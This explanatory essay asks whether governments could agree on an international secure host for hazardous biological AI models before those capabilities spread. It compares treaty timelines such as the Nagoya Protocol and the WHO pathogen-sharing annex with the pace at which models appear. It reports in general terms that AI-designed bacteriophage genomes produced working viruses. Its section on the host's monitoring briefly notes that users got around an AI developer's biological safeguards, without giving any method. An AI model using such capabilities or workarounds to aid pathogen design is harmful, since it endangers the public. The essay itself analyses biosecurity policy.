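# Treaty negotiation timescales and the pace of biological AI: could international hosting be agreed in time?

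## What international hosting would involve, and which dates matter

Biological AI models are trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design biological molecules. Most are ordinary research tools, but a few might help someone design a more dangerous virus or toxin. Some researchers want to keep those few, and the most sensitive data, in secure environments that only approved people can use. One proposal is for a body of many states to run such an environment. Agreements on sharing biological material have taken years to negotiate, while notable models appear months apart and many are free to download. For the proposal to work, governments would have to agree before the capabilities had spread beyond anyone's control.

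### What the models do, and why a few cause concern

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, is a benign example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months. AlphaFold 3 predicts it from the amino acid sequence, and a drug researcher can then search the predicted structure for places where a medicine might attach.

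Other models can compose sequences as well as interpret them. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, learned from about 9 trillion DNA base pairs by predicting the next letter of a sequence, much as a chatbot's model learns to predict the next word. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to compose complete genomes, and 16 of the designs became working bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) that killed *E. coli*. Bacteriophages do not infect people, and doctors may one day use designed ones to treat antibiotic-resistant infections. The worry is that someone could apply the same capability to a human pathogen.

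Much of the difference between a harmless model and a hazardous one lies in the data. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Carter and Butchello (2026) give as their example of high risk a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory results on how different variants behave. Their example of very low risk is a model that scores whether a protein will interact with other molecules. Evo 2 offers some evidence that withholding data limits a model. Its developers left viruses that infect human cells out of the training data, which weakened the model's predictions about human viruses, as Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) note in *The time window before biological AI spreads*. Somebody who holds the missing data might be able to restore the ability, which is why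 proposals for secure hosting usually cover datasets as well as models.

The hazardous share of biological AI models and data looks small. Most models so far pose no substantial risk, according to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, an article on reviewing models before anyone trains them. About 1% of data would need extra restrictions under Biosecurity Data Levels, a proposed grading of pathogen data by its potential for misuse, according to an estimate in The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*. Some people doubt that even this portion matters much yet. The Congressional Research Service, in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), points out that a design is only a prediction until someone synthesises and tests it, and that many designs may not work. The bacteriophage experiment weakens that objection for small, simple viruses but doesn't settle the matter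 for human pathogens.

### What a host would do

A trained model has three parts: the code, the training data and the weights. The weights are numbers, adjusted during training, that hold what the model has learned. Open weights are published for download, and nobody can recall them once others have copied them. A skilled user with the full model can retrain it, pass it on or remove its safeguards. Keeping the weights private does not always help, because a competent team with the published code, the training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent model.

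Managed access means that only verified users can use a model or dataset, under conditions that depend on its risk. Developers already practise it in various forms. Anyone can query a version of AlphaFold 3 through an application programming interface (API), which sends requests to the developer's computers and returns answers without handing over the model. Google DeepMind lets only academic and other non-commercial users download the weights. For general-purpose AI, The Irish Times (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet users before giving them advanced capabilities, and monitor how accounts behave.

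Intergovernmental hosting means keeping hazardous models or data in a secure environment run by, or under the authority of, a body of many states. The daily work would differ little from what a careful company does, but the international body would make the decisions. The case for this is mostly about trust. Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that some foreign scientists would find it difficult to take part in a platform run by a US government laboratory. Trump and colleagues have a similar worry that private gatekeepers who choose "trusted" users narrowly would favour institutions with cloud contracts and government connections.

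The host would first take custody of the weights and the sensitive data. It would store them on its own secure computers and run queries there, so that users received results but never the files. For datasets, this is usually done in a trusted research environment, where researchers send code to the data and the data stay where they are. Some scientists need more than query results. They may want to fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) or inspect its weights to check a published result. For these cases, Carter and Butchello suggest protected infrastructure where people can work on the weights but cannot export them.

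The host would also have to check who its users are. For a low-risk tool, a working institutional email address might be enough. For riskier ones, the checks could extend to a government identity document, a video call, a publication record, and eventually the plans and funding documents for a particular project. *Know your scientist* proposes moving much of this work to universities and research institutes. A scientist would apply through a home institution, and the host would keep a list of institutions whose endorsement it accepts. This would save labour, but small firms would need a larger sponsor. Carter and Butchello also heard repeatedly that tests of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South, and the proposal could make this worse. A company can tolerate that complaint, but an international body with members from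 the Global South probably could not.

The host would also monitor use by logging queries, watching for unusual volumes or patterns, and flagging requests that involved a high-risk pathogen. Staff could follow up with the user or refuse to produce the output. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of controls across a model's life, adds incident reporting and human authorisation at safety-critical stages. A few of Carter and Butchello's participants suggested a link to law enforcement, which would be awkward for an international host because it would have to decide which country's police to call. Some users could still evade these controls. The Congressional Research Service describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic disclosed that people had got around its biological safeguards and its blocks on certain regions. They were working scientists, and Anthropic did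 not claim that they meant harm.

### The pathogen-sharing precedent

Access and benefit-sharing rules require those who use a country's biological material or data to share the resulting benefits with that country. They respond to an old complaint that companies take a plant or microbe from one country, make a profitable product from it, and send nothing back. The Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 treaty under the Convention on Biological Diversity, sets such rules for genetic resources in general. Digital sequence information, meaning genetic sequence data stored and shared electronically, has complicated these rules because a laboratory can now work from a sequence without the physical sample.

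The World Health Organization (WHO) is building a separate scheme for pandemics. Its member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, and *Pathogen sharing in the digital age* (Jon, 2025) describes the pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) system as the agreement's central bargain. Countries would promptly share samples and sequences of dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers that used them would give something in return. *Beyond frictionless access* (Shao, 2026) lists what the agreement already fixes, including binding contracts with participating manufacturers and a target of giving WHO access to 20% of real-time production in a pandemic emergency. The detailed rules belong in the PABS annex. The Intergovernmental Working Group (IGWG) of WHO member states began negotiating that annex in July 2025 and had not finished by November 2026.

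The resemblance to AI hosting is partly practical. *Comments on PABS Systems INB 9* (NUS Centre for International Law, 2024) explains that a 2024 draft would have sent samples to WHO-coordinated laboratories and sequences to designated databases, with duties on whoever used them. *Open access or open extraction*, in The Brussels Times, argues for registering every user of PABS data, with a verified affiliation, a standard access agreement and some monitoring of use. An AI host would need much the same arrangements. The resemblance is also political, because states that gave up free use of a dataset or model would presumably want something in return, and guaranteed access to the hosted models is an obvious candidate.

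Biosecurity specialists cite a more modest precedent. Carter and Butchello point to GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus sequences that asks users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. Nobody appears to have proposed the PABS system as the template for hosting AI models, and the analogy is weak in one respect. Pathogen-sharing systems exist to move samples and sequences quickly to many laboratories, whereas a host for hazardous models would exist largely to stop copies from moving.

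As of November 2026, no government appears to have formally proposed intergovernmental hosting of biological AI models. Scientists who met in London in April 2026 for the International Dialogue on AI Safety issued a related statement, which *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) summarises. The scientists asked states for tiered oversight and coordinated screening of synthetic DNA orders, but not for shared custody of models.

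Existing and planned hosts each lack some part of what international hosting would require. Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026 with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The announcement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted in *Great Britain*, describes an independent non-profit that will develop defences with international partners, but it does not give other states a share in running the lab. *AI and the Future of Medical Countermeasures to Protect Against Biological Threats* recommends US national laboratories as secure places to train models on sensitive data, so hosting there would also be national. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international funder of vaccine research, plans a platform with stricter checks for riskier tools, but CEPI is not an organisation of states.

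The European Molecular Biology Laboratory is an intergovernmental organisation whose bioinformatics institute already runs a small pilot repository of biological AI models, which *EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) in 2025* described as a way to help scientists find and reuse each other's work. An intergovernmental organisation can evidently host such models, but hosting them securely and refusing some users would be a different task.

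### Two timetables

A treaty passes through several stages, and accounts of how long one "took" often stop at different stages. The Nagoya Protocol is an example of the full sequence. Most of the dates below come from the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Becoming a Party*.

| Stage | What happens | Nagoya Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments formally agree to open talks | Early 2004 |
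| Negotiation | Delegates work out a text | About six years |
| Adoption | The negotiating states approve the final text | 29 October 2010 |
| Signature | States declare that they intend to join | 92 signatories, February 2011 to February 2012 |
| Ratification | States complete domestic approval and consent to be bound | Fiftieth instrument in July 2014 |
| Entry into force | The treaty begins to bind its parties | 12 October 2014 |
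| Operation | The promised arrangements work in practice | No single date; depends on national rules |

Signing a treaty creates no positive duties, but a signatory must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A signatory to a hosting treaty would arguably breach that duty if its own laboratory published hazardous weights. Some restraint might therefore begin well before the treaty entered into force. The Nagoya Protocol entered into force 44 months after it opened for signature.

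The last row of the table matters most for a hosting agreement. Entry into force would create obligations, but it would not supply secure computers, trained staff or a list of approved users, so "negotiating time" here means the months from a formal mandate until the agreed arrangement operates. States can sometimes start earlier voluntarily, as they did with the WHO BioHub, a store for shared pathogen samples.

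A model's stages are shorter and less orderly than a treaty's. Training comes first, usually out of public view. The developer may then restrict release to an API or selected partners. Replication occurs when another group builds a model with similar abilities, and open release when somebody publishes weights that anyone can download. The "diffusion window" is the time from a capability's first appearance under restricted access until people subject to no controls can obtain it. If a group publishes its weights on the day it announces a new capability, the window is zero.

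In their article, Trump and colleagues use a related term, "embargo window", for the period after a developer or evaluator notices a worrying capability and before it becomes widely available. The formal versions they cite are short. For example, a White House order of June 2026, written for cybersecurity, lets developers give the US government access for up to 30 days before a planned release. Trump and colleagues think 30 days is far too short for biology, where assessing a model's behaviour may take weeks or months.

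How the two timetables compare depends on which stages are measured. Nagoya took about six years from the start of talks to adoption, but more than ten from mandate to entry into force. Jon counts three years of negotiation up to the Pandemic Agreement's adoption. However, KEI's *Table top simulations and licensing proposals round out country submissions* explains that states cannot sign it until the World Health Assembly adopts the PABS annex, so there is still no date for the agreement to take effect. On the model side, a single open release closes the diffusion window, but replication by a second careful company may not, because that company can restrict access too.

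Start dates matter as much as durations, because the two processes do not start together. No formal mandate to negotiate hosting appears to exist, so negotiations have not begun, while OpenAI is already giving vetted biodefence users restricted access to life-science capabilities. However, the biosecurity specialist Jaime Yassif argues that most of the data needed to train future biological models do not yet exist. If she is right, an agreement that came too late for the models of 2026 could still be in force before a later and more dangerous capability first appeared.

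## Four views on whether governments could act in time

No government has proposed intergovernmental hosting, so few people have argued directly about whether it could arrive in time. Many have argued about related subjects, such as AI law in general, national rules for biological models, and the pathogen-sharing annex, and four positions come up repeatedly. Some people think any treaty would come too late. Others think an agreement among all states is worth waiting for. A third group would start with the developers, funders and governments that are ready now and bring in the rest later. A fourth thinks there is more time than the pace of new models suggests, and Yassif's point about missing training data is an argument for this view. A person could sensibly hold two of these positions.

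### A treaty would come too late

This view draws on the pacing problem, which is the tendency of law to fall behind technology. Set out as an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments make laws and treaties through steps that take years.
2. AI capabilities change substantially within months.
3. Drafters write rules to fit the technology they know.
4. Therefore, by the time the rules take effect, the technology has moved on and they no longer fit it.

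Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) support the first two premises in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review to which more than 100 experts contributed. They write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. One of their examples bears on the third premise. Some current rules are stricter for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than the drafters assumed. A hosting treaty that defined hazardous models by their training compute could become outdated in the same way before enough states had ratified it.

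That review covers general-purpose AI. Teran (2026) reaches a similar judgement about biological AI in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a twice-yearly survey for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Teran thinks that capability is still growing faster than governance, and that the time left to set up effective oversight is shrinking. This is an expert's reading of recent events, and Teran does not measure how fast capability or governance is growing.

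Delay is more serious for hosting than for regulation, because a government can amend an outdated regulation but cannot recall open weights. If a hosting agreement arrives two years late, the host can still keep a copy of every model downloaded in those two years, but other people will have copies too.

Collingridge's dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980, is about knowledge more than speed. Early in a technology's life, governments could change its course fairly easily, but they can't foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are plain, industries and users usually depend on the technology, and changing course is difficult and expensive.

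Faster diplomacy would solve the pacing problem, but governments would still have to decide, on thin evidence, which models belonged in the international host. Bengio and colleagues call a current version of this problem the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for proof may leave society exposed. Waiting is especially risky when models can be downloaded, because nobody can find and delete all the copies.

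Writers on AI governance often treat both arguments as settled. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026), a preprint that proposes release checks for AI companies, opens with them as background. Estimates of whether governments will be too slow are rarer. One comes from *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), which used a Policy Delphi, an anonymous survey in several rounds that tries to map where experts disagree instead of pushing them towards consensus. The researchers invited 203 specialists from universities, think tanks, industry and European Union institutions to take part in mid-2024. The first round drew 22 responses and the second 19, from 29 people in all.

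In the first round, 28% of those who answered thought it likely or very likely that treaties or international bodies would have established robust instruments of global AI governance by the end of the decade, while 37% thought it unlikely or very unlikely and the rest chose the midpoint. In a panel of 22, that is six people against eight. But 86% thought such instruments desirable. The panel agreed much more about pace, with 81% expecting AI to develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up. On a question somewhat closer to hosting, 46% thought it unlikely that safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models, including open ones, within a few years.

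Six against eight is weak support for pessimism about treaties. The panel was small and European, about nine in ten of the people invited did not answer the first round, and the survey is more than two years old. It also asked about global AI governance as a whole. A secure facility for a few biological models is a much narrower project, though it might not be easier to agree on if states come to regard those models as strategic assets. The panel also had reasons for doubt other than speed. Respondents thought that geopolitical competition made global governance harder, and they rated cooperation through the United Nations well below standard-setting bodies and other international agreements.

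One panel member rejected the pacing problem outright, calling it an old argument that is "not universally true" and pointing to European data protection law and the EU's AI Act, which avoid tying their rules to a particular technology. In this respondent's view, law sets out what a society expects, and new technologies have to conform. A hosting agreement could follow that approach by defining hazardous models by what they can do and leaving the list of models to a technical committee that meets often. That would largely deal with the third premise. The objection that an agreement would come too late would then be much weaker for models that nobody has trained yet, but it would still hold for models whose weights are already published, because this approach would do nothing about them.

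The same premises can also lead to the opposite conclusion. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, says that unpredictable breakthroughs make forward-looking governance difficult and that no agile global mechanism exists. It recommends a framework centred on the United Nations, with widely accepted standards "at the earliest opportunity". If a process is bound to be slow, there is more reason to start soon. But the obstacles the paper lists, including unequal national capacities, unclear accountability and geopolitical rivalry, tend to prolong negotiations.

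### Agreement among all states is worth the delay

Delegates to the talks on the PABS annex have made the fullest case for patience. After the session of September 2026, Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that a few delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. They reason that a country which detects a dangerous pathogen has samples and sequences that other countries need. It will share them promptly if it trusts the terms, and it is more likely to trust terms that it helped to write. One developing-country delegate told Ramakrishnan that countries like theirs could not accept a duty to share while developed countries resisted access contracts and early benefits. A quick agreement that left such countries dissatisfied might therefore produce a system that receives few samples or sequences.

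One objection is that manufacturers can often get the sequences anyway, from open databases. Pakistan, speaking for countries in WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, responded at the opening of the ninth IGWG meeting on 2 November 2026: "Availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access" (quoted in Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Traceability matters because a country that can see who used its data can ask for something in return.

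At the same meeting, WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus addressed the worry that an agreement among all states takes too long. "You do not need to design a perfect system for all time," he told delegates. He said they needed one that worked, was fair, and could be strengthened with experience, and he asked them to separate what was essential from what was desirable.

So Tedros supports universal agreement, but hardly delay. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* quotes him warning in July 2026 that "the next pandemic will not wait". Third World Network (2026), an advocacy group close to the developing countries' position, recalled in a statement to the IGWG that he and Brazil's president had told world leaders in an open letter that every month without the annex leaves the world less prepared. The group countered that the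 world is also less prepared every time someone obtains pathogen material without signing a contract. So both camps agree that delay does harm, but they differ over whether bad terms would do more. The delay continues, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

All of these speakers were talking about pathogens, and their reasoning applies only partly to AI models. One reason is that the next outbreak could begin almost anywhere, so each country missing from a pathogen-sharing system leaves a gap, whereas far fewer countries build leading AI models. In figures that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, the United States accounted for 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 and China for 24.2%. The figures cover all kinds of AI, and biological models may be more scattered because university laboratories build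 many of them. Even so, a host would probably need only a modest number of members to take custody of most hazardous models.

On the other hand, a single absent state could do more damage to a hosting scheme than to a pathogen-sharing system. It could let its laboratories publish hazardous model weights for anyone in the world to use, whereas a state outside a pathogen-sharing system withholds only its own samples. Wide membership therefore matters for hosting too, but mainly among states with laboratories able to build such models.

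Countries that supply data but build no models would also have less legal leverage in hosting talks than they have in the pathogen talks, though they would have some. South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental policy organisation of developing countries, told the IGWG that the annex must follow existing access and benefit-sharing law. Under that law, a user needs a country's prior informed consent, meaning permission on terms both sides agree in advance, before using its biological resources or sequence information. This gives supplier countries a recognised claim to bargain with. Model weights are neither a biological resource nor a sequence, and it is doubtful that a country could demand a say over a model merely because some of its sequences were in the training data. Its claim would be stronger over sensitive datasets, which a host would also keep.

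Pakistan's distinction almost reverses when the subject is misuse. A sequence that anyone can copy anonymously is a poor substitute for traceable access if a country wants benefits, but its availability somewhere is enough for a person who wants to make a weapon. The distinction keeps some value for honest scientists, who may well prefer a host with current models, technical support and a lawful record of use to an old download of uncertain origin. Their use of the host wouldn't make the stray copies any safer.

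Tedros's idea of an improvable system is more persuasive. A host could open with few members, a small budget and simple checks on users, and improve on all of these later. But it would need strict custody of model weights from the start, because a leak could not be undone. A pathogen sample can stay in a national laboratory's freezer until diplomats agree on the annex, whereas a model's weights may have spread by then. Patience is therefore reasonable for the parts of a hosting agreement that cover benefits and membership, but the case for it is much weaker for custody, which would have to come first.

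### Start with those who already have control, and widen later

If custody has to come first, it makes sense to start with whoever has the files. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, made a version of this case in August 2024, in Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules*. He thought the United States and other leading countries should first set up their own governance systems and "ultimately" aim for international harmonisation. Anita Cicero, the centre's deputy director, and her co-authors had proposed some first steps in *Science*. They wanted governments to evaluate biological models trained on very large amounts of biological data or on especially sensitive data before release, whether or not the work was publicly funded. They also wanted companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

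The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets out a more general principle that duties should match each party's actual control over models, interfaces and permissions. Where harm would be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance, and keeping the option of rolling a system back or shutting it down. Developers can do all of this now. A company can decide this week to withhold a model's weights, and a research funder can make the same restraint a condition of its next grant. Developers have already begun to some extent. Teran notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both launched life-sciences products, and that advanced capabilities are becoming concentrated in such managed-access programmes for businesses.

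An agreement might also need only a few governments. On the 2024 figures, an understanding between the United States and China would cover nearly nine in ten notable AI models. Teran saw a possible opening for official cooperation on biosecurity and AI safety in the US Treasury Secretary's remarks after the two countries' summit in May 2026. Some of the European panel wanted a different group of states to set up a "CERN for AI", modelled on the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund and govern jointly. One respondent suggested €100 billion over ten years. These panellists wanted to counter the power of large technology companies and did not mention biosecurity, but a jointly owned laboratory could presumably hold restricted models too.

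Critics of this approach doubt that developers will keep their promises. In the second round of the Delphi, 80% of respondents disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation. One complained that companies in Britain had broken their promise to give testers early access to models. According to Bengio and colleagues, companies have an incentive to break such promises because delaying a release for extra testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival.

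Governments acting alone can also be slow. Axios reported in 2024 that, from that October, US researchers with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened their orders. In the spring of 2026, Teran still described the American screening framework as voluntary and welcomed a bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, that would require the suppliers themselves to screen. Making suppliers check their customers is one of the least disputed ideas in biosecurity, but the US, the country best placed to require it, was still debating a law nearly two years after the Axios report.

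A small coalition also can't bind outsiders. The World Internet Conference wrote in its 2025 paper that individual countries and regions struggle to constrain AI effectively, yet none can escape its effects. A developer who dislikes the coalition's rules might move to a country without them. Many governments may lack the means to join in properly. In its later report, the World Internet Conference examined public information on 24 countries up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30%, so at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for governing data, supply chains and open-source AI. The proportion was also below 30% for reporting incidents and near misses. The sample was not meant to represent the world, and the assessment concerned frontier AI in general, but a coalition of willing states could easily have very few capable members.

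These objections count against relying on a small coalition permanently, but they don't show that waiting for everyone would be better, since a universal treaty would face the same uneven capacities and the same companies. The weaker part of the plan is the promise to widen the coalition later. Founding members would write the rules, choose the location and decide who counted as a legitimate user, and latecomers would have to accept those terms or stay out. In the annex talks, Indonesia said that no country wants its pandemic response to "depend on charity", and a host that offered access as a favour would probably meet the same resentment. Founders could reduce this risk by promising later members seats, votes and access from the start, though the first negotiation would then take longer.

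### There is more time than release counts suggest

Some specialists doubt that dangerous capability grows about as fast as new models appear, which the arguments so far have mostly assumed. Axios reported that Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, of the biodefence programme at George Mason University, told a Washington event in August 2024 that "producing biological weapons is very complex, very complicated". She wanted researchers to find out what biological AI models can do in laboratory settings before governments regulated them. At the time, experts at OpenAI, the research organisation RAND and elsewhere also believed that large language models (the kind behind chatbots) did not raise the risk of a biological weapon, partly because there was too little data to train them.

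That judgement about chatbots is now dated. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The broader argument about biology does not depend on that judgement. On this view, a count of releases is a poor measure of hazard because it includes many harmless or near-identical models. The sensitive data behind a hazardous model come from slow, expensive experiments, and somebody in a laboratory still has to build and test whatever the model designs. Serious danger should therefore increase at about the pace of laboratory work, which is much slower than that of software.

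Recent evidence supports parts of this. Teran reports that data remain a bottleneck for biological AI tools. Teran also surveys early studies of real work, which found that AI does not yet help novices much with hands-on laboratory tasks, and considers such studies much more informative about risk than standard benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues, writing about general-purpose AI, think it plausible that shortages of data or energy will slow progress before 2030, but equally plausible that progress will continue at its present rate or speed up sharply.

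But Teran's survey also found that AI gives substantial help with computational biology, where biological AI models are used, seldom by novices. A finding that beginners still fail at laboratory work offers little reassurance about a trained virologist who already has a laboratory and lacks only a good design.

Companies increasingly keep valuable biological data to themselves. This data bottleneck should slow copying by rivals, but Teran points out that it could also make the strongest capabilities less visible to outsiders. A government might then learn of a dangerous capability only some time after it appeared, and begin negotiating with less time than it thought it had. An international host would also need the cooperation of the companies that owned the data.

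The most serious challenge to this view comes from automated laboratories. In a closed-loop system, an AI model proposes a design, robots make and test it, and the results are used to improve the model. Such a system would produce its own training data and do much of the bench work, so it could relieve both bottlenecks the argument depends on. Teran expects these systems to emerge and to bring "compounding capability gains" that would be hard to foresee or reverse, and notes that a science hub in Shanghai is already bringing AI-driven molecular design, synthesis and testing together in one place. In 2024, Cicero raised the related possibility that remotely operated laboratories might let people with less expertise work towards a new pathogen by trial and error. It is unclear how soon any of this will work for pathogens, as distinct from enzymes or drug molecules.

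Ouagrham-Gormley's advice to understand first and regulate afterwards is sensible if laboratory work imposes a long delay. If the delay is short, her advice leads to Collingridge's dilemma, because the evidence will arrive only after the models are widely available. Negotiators could hedge by opening talks while the research continues and leaving the list of hosted models blank until the evidence improves.

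### The cruxes

Much of the disagreement comes down to a comparison of dates. Suppose that governments agree to open negotiations in month *M*, and that the negotiating time is *N* months. A dangerous capability first appears under restricted access in month *A*, and its diffusion window lasts *D* months. The host is in time for that capability if

*M* + *N* < *A* + *D*.

People who think a treaty would come too late expect *N* to be large and the right-hand side to be close. Starting with willing parties is meant to reduce *N*. Slow data collection and laboratory work would push *A* further into the future. People who would wait until all states agree accept a larger *N* in return for an agreement that more countries will honour. The answer has to be worked out separately for each capability, because each has its own *A* and *D*.

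Four questions would do most to settle the matter:

1. How long must an agreement take? The Nagoya Protocol and the PABS annex suggest many years, but both deal with who profits from biological material, which may be harder to settle than who guards a small set of files. It also matters whether a host needs a ratified treaty before it can open.
2. How fast does capability grow? The relevant date is the first appearance of a model that would materially help a skilled person to make a dangerous pathogen. The number of models released each year is at best an indirect guide to it.
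3. How fast does capability spread? No negotiation, however short, can help with a model whose developer publishes the weights at once. If the capability depends on private data that rivals can't easily reproduce, *D* might be several years.
4. What remains controllable afterwards? A host that missed one model might still hold the data needed for its successors, or offer a service good enough that most scientists had no reason to keep copies of their own. The more of this there is, the less it matters that an agreement was late for the first dangerous model.

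## Why the Nagoya Protocol took more than a decade

The Nagoya Protocol is an obvious precedent for how long a hosting agreement might take, because it set terms for the use of biological material and almost every government could take part in the talks. The Convention on Biological Diversity secretariat's *History* gives the date of each step, which shows how long each stage took.

Fair sharing of benefits had been one of the convention's three objectives since it entered into force in December 1993. Work on detailed rules began in May 1998, when the Conference of the Parties (COP), the convention's governing body, decided to set up a panel of experts to clarify the basic concepts. Two years later the COP created a working group to write guidelines. The group met once, for five days, and the COP adopted the voluntary Bonn Guidelines in April 2002, 23 months after creating the group.

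Governments agreed on the guidelines quickly, but they had little effect. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), only a limited number of countries passed access and benefit-sharing laws after adopting the guidelines. In September 2002, at the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg, governments called for negotiations on an international regime. The COP did not meet again until February 2004, when it gave the working group a formal mandate to negotiate one.

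| Date | Step | Months from mandate |
|---|---|---|
| May 1998 | COP decides to set up an expert panel | −69 |
| May 2000 | COP creates the working group | −45 |
| April 2002 | Parties adopt the Bonn Guidelines | −22 |
| September 2002 | Johannesburg summit calls for negotiations | −17 |
| February 2004 | COP gives the mandate to negotiate | 0 |
| February 2005 | First negotiating session | 12 |
| November 2009 | Parties agree on a single negotiating text | 69 |
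| March 2010 | Co-chairs table the first draft protocol | 73 |
| 29 October 2010 | Parties adopt the Protocol | 80 |
| 12 October 2014 | The Protocol enters into force | 128 |

Accounts of the talks differ on how long they lasted, mostly because eighty months, or six years and eight months, can be rounded to six or seven years. IISD gives six years, as does *Introducing the Aichi Nagoya Protocol on ABS*, which the legal advocacy group Natural Justice wrote on the day the talks ended. The *Summary report, 18–29 October 2010* (2010) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on United Nations environmental talks, gives seven years in one place and ten in another. Ten is about right if the count starts with the working group's creation in 2000. All of these figures cover only the time up to adoption.

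### Where the time went

The secretariat counts eleven negotiating meetings from 2005 to 2010. They took up 56 days over more than five and a half years. The first came a full year after the mandate, and there were none between early February 2006 and October 2007. The pace picked up only towards the end, with 36 of the 56 days falling in the last 19 months.

The COP met every two years, and the working group depended on it for instructions, which explains some of the delay. In March 2006 the COP told the group to finish before the 2010 meeting, which left more than four years. Governments had also not agreed on what kind of document they were writing. The 2004 mandate asked for an "instrument/instruments", and in 2008 the COP still avoided prejudging whether the result would be legally binding. The parties did not have a single text to work from until November 2009. The following March the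 co-chairs, Fernando Casas of Colombia and Timothy Hodges of Canada, tabled a draft protocol, and the parties adopted a treaty seven months later.

The negotiations needed more than those seven months. Expert groups had already spent time on certificates of origin, definitions, compliance and traditional knowledge, and governments had learned which demands the others would refuse. But at the rate delegates met in 2010, they could have held all the earlier sessions in about eleven months. Some of the 80 months was spent waiting, and negotiators on AI hosting could avoid much of that wait by meeting continuously.

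Ratification took the other 48 months. The Protocol needed 50 ratifications and then a 90-day wait. In the meantime, an interim committee met three times to prepare an information exchange, compliance procedures and help for poorer countries. The first meeting of the parties opened the day after entry into force, and it still had to set up a compliance committee. If negotiating time is counted until an arrangement operates, 128 months is therefore a slight underestimate.

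### What the governments disagreed about

Most of the world's biodiversity is in developing countries, while the companies and research institutes that make money from it are usually in developed countries. Negotiators often call the first group provider countries and the second user countries. Most of the disputes were about how far a provider should keep rights over its material after it left the country.

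Countries disagreed about whether benefit-sharing should cover derivatives, such as a useful compound that a company extracts from a plant without using the plant's genes. Developing countries wanted these covered, but developed countries feared that the duty would spread to ordinary products and commodities. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *COP 10 Decision X/1* defines a derivative as a naturally occurring biochemical compound that results from the genetic expression or metabolism of biological or genetic resources, even if it contains no genes. It also defines "utilization" to include research on the biochemical composition of genetic resources. The article on scope does not mention derivatives, however, so a lawyer has to combine the definitions to conclude that they are covered.

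**Compliance in user countries.** A provider country can require a permit, but it cannot enforce it in another country where the laboratory is. Developing countries therefore wanted user countries to set up mandatory checkpoints, where a company would have to show where its material came from and on what terms. Developed countries objected to the paperwork and to disclosing information that might be confidential. The Protocol requires each party to designate at least one checkpoint, but gives it considerable freedom over what to ask there. Parties must also act against users who break the rules, but can choose how. Negotiators dropped a proposal for an international ombudsperson.

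Indigenous and local communities often know a plant's uses before any company does. The Protocol covers this traditional knowledge, but delegates could not agree on cases where a company had found it in a book or another public source. Some Asian countries strongly defended a clause on this, while the European Union and Canada preferred to leave the matter to the World Intellectual Property Organization. The clause stayed in dispute throughout the conference, and negotiators then deleted it.

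On pathogens, developed countries wanted quick, simplified access to samples in a health emergency, while developing countries wanted a share of the benefits, above all affordable treatments. Delegates agreed early on what the provision should cover but argued over its wording until the end. Under the final text, countries are to "pay due regard" to emergencies and may consider the need for fast access and fast benefit-sharing. The PABS annex deals with the same bargain.

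Negotiators also disagreed about whether the Protocol should apply to material collected before it existed. The African Group held that users should share benefits from new uses of this material, and should at least be encouraged to share them from uses already under way. Saez (2010), in *Compromise UN Protocol Treaty Against Biopiracy Adopted In Japan*, reported that the American industry body BIO had warned that retroactive rules would discourage research. The Protocol does not address the question, but it includes a request that the parties consider a global benefit-sharing mechanism for cases where nobody can obtain consent. This mechanism might one day cover old collections.

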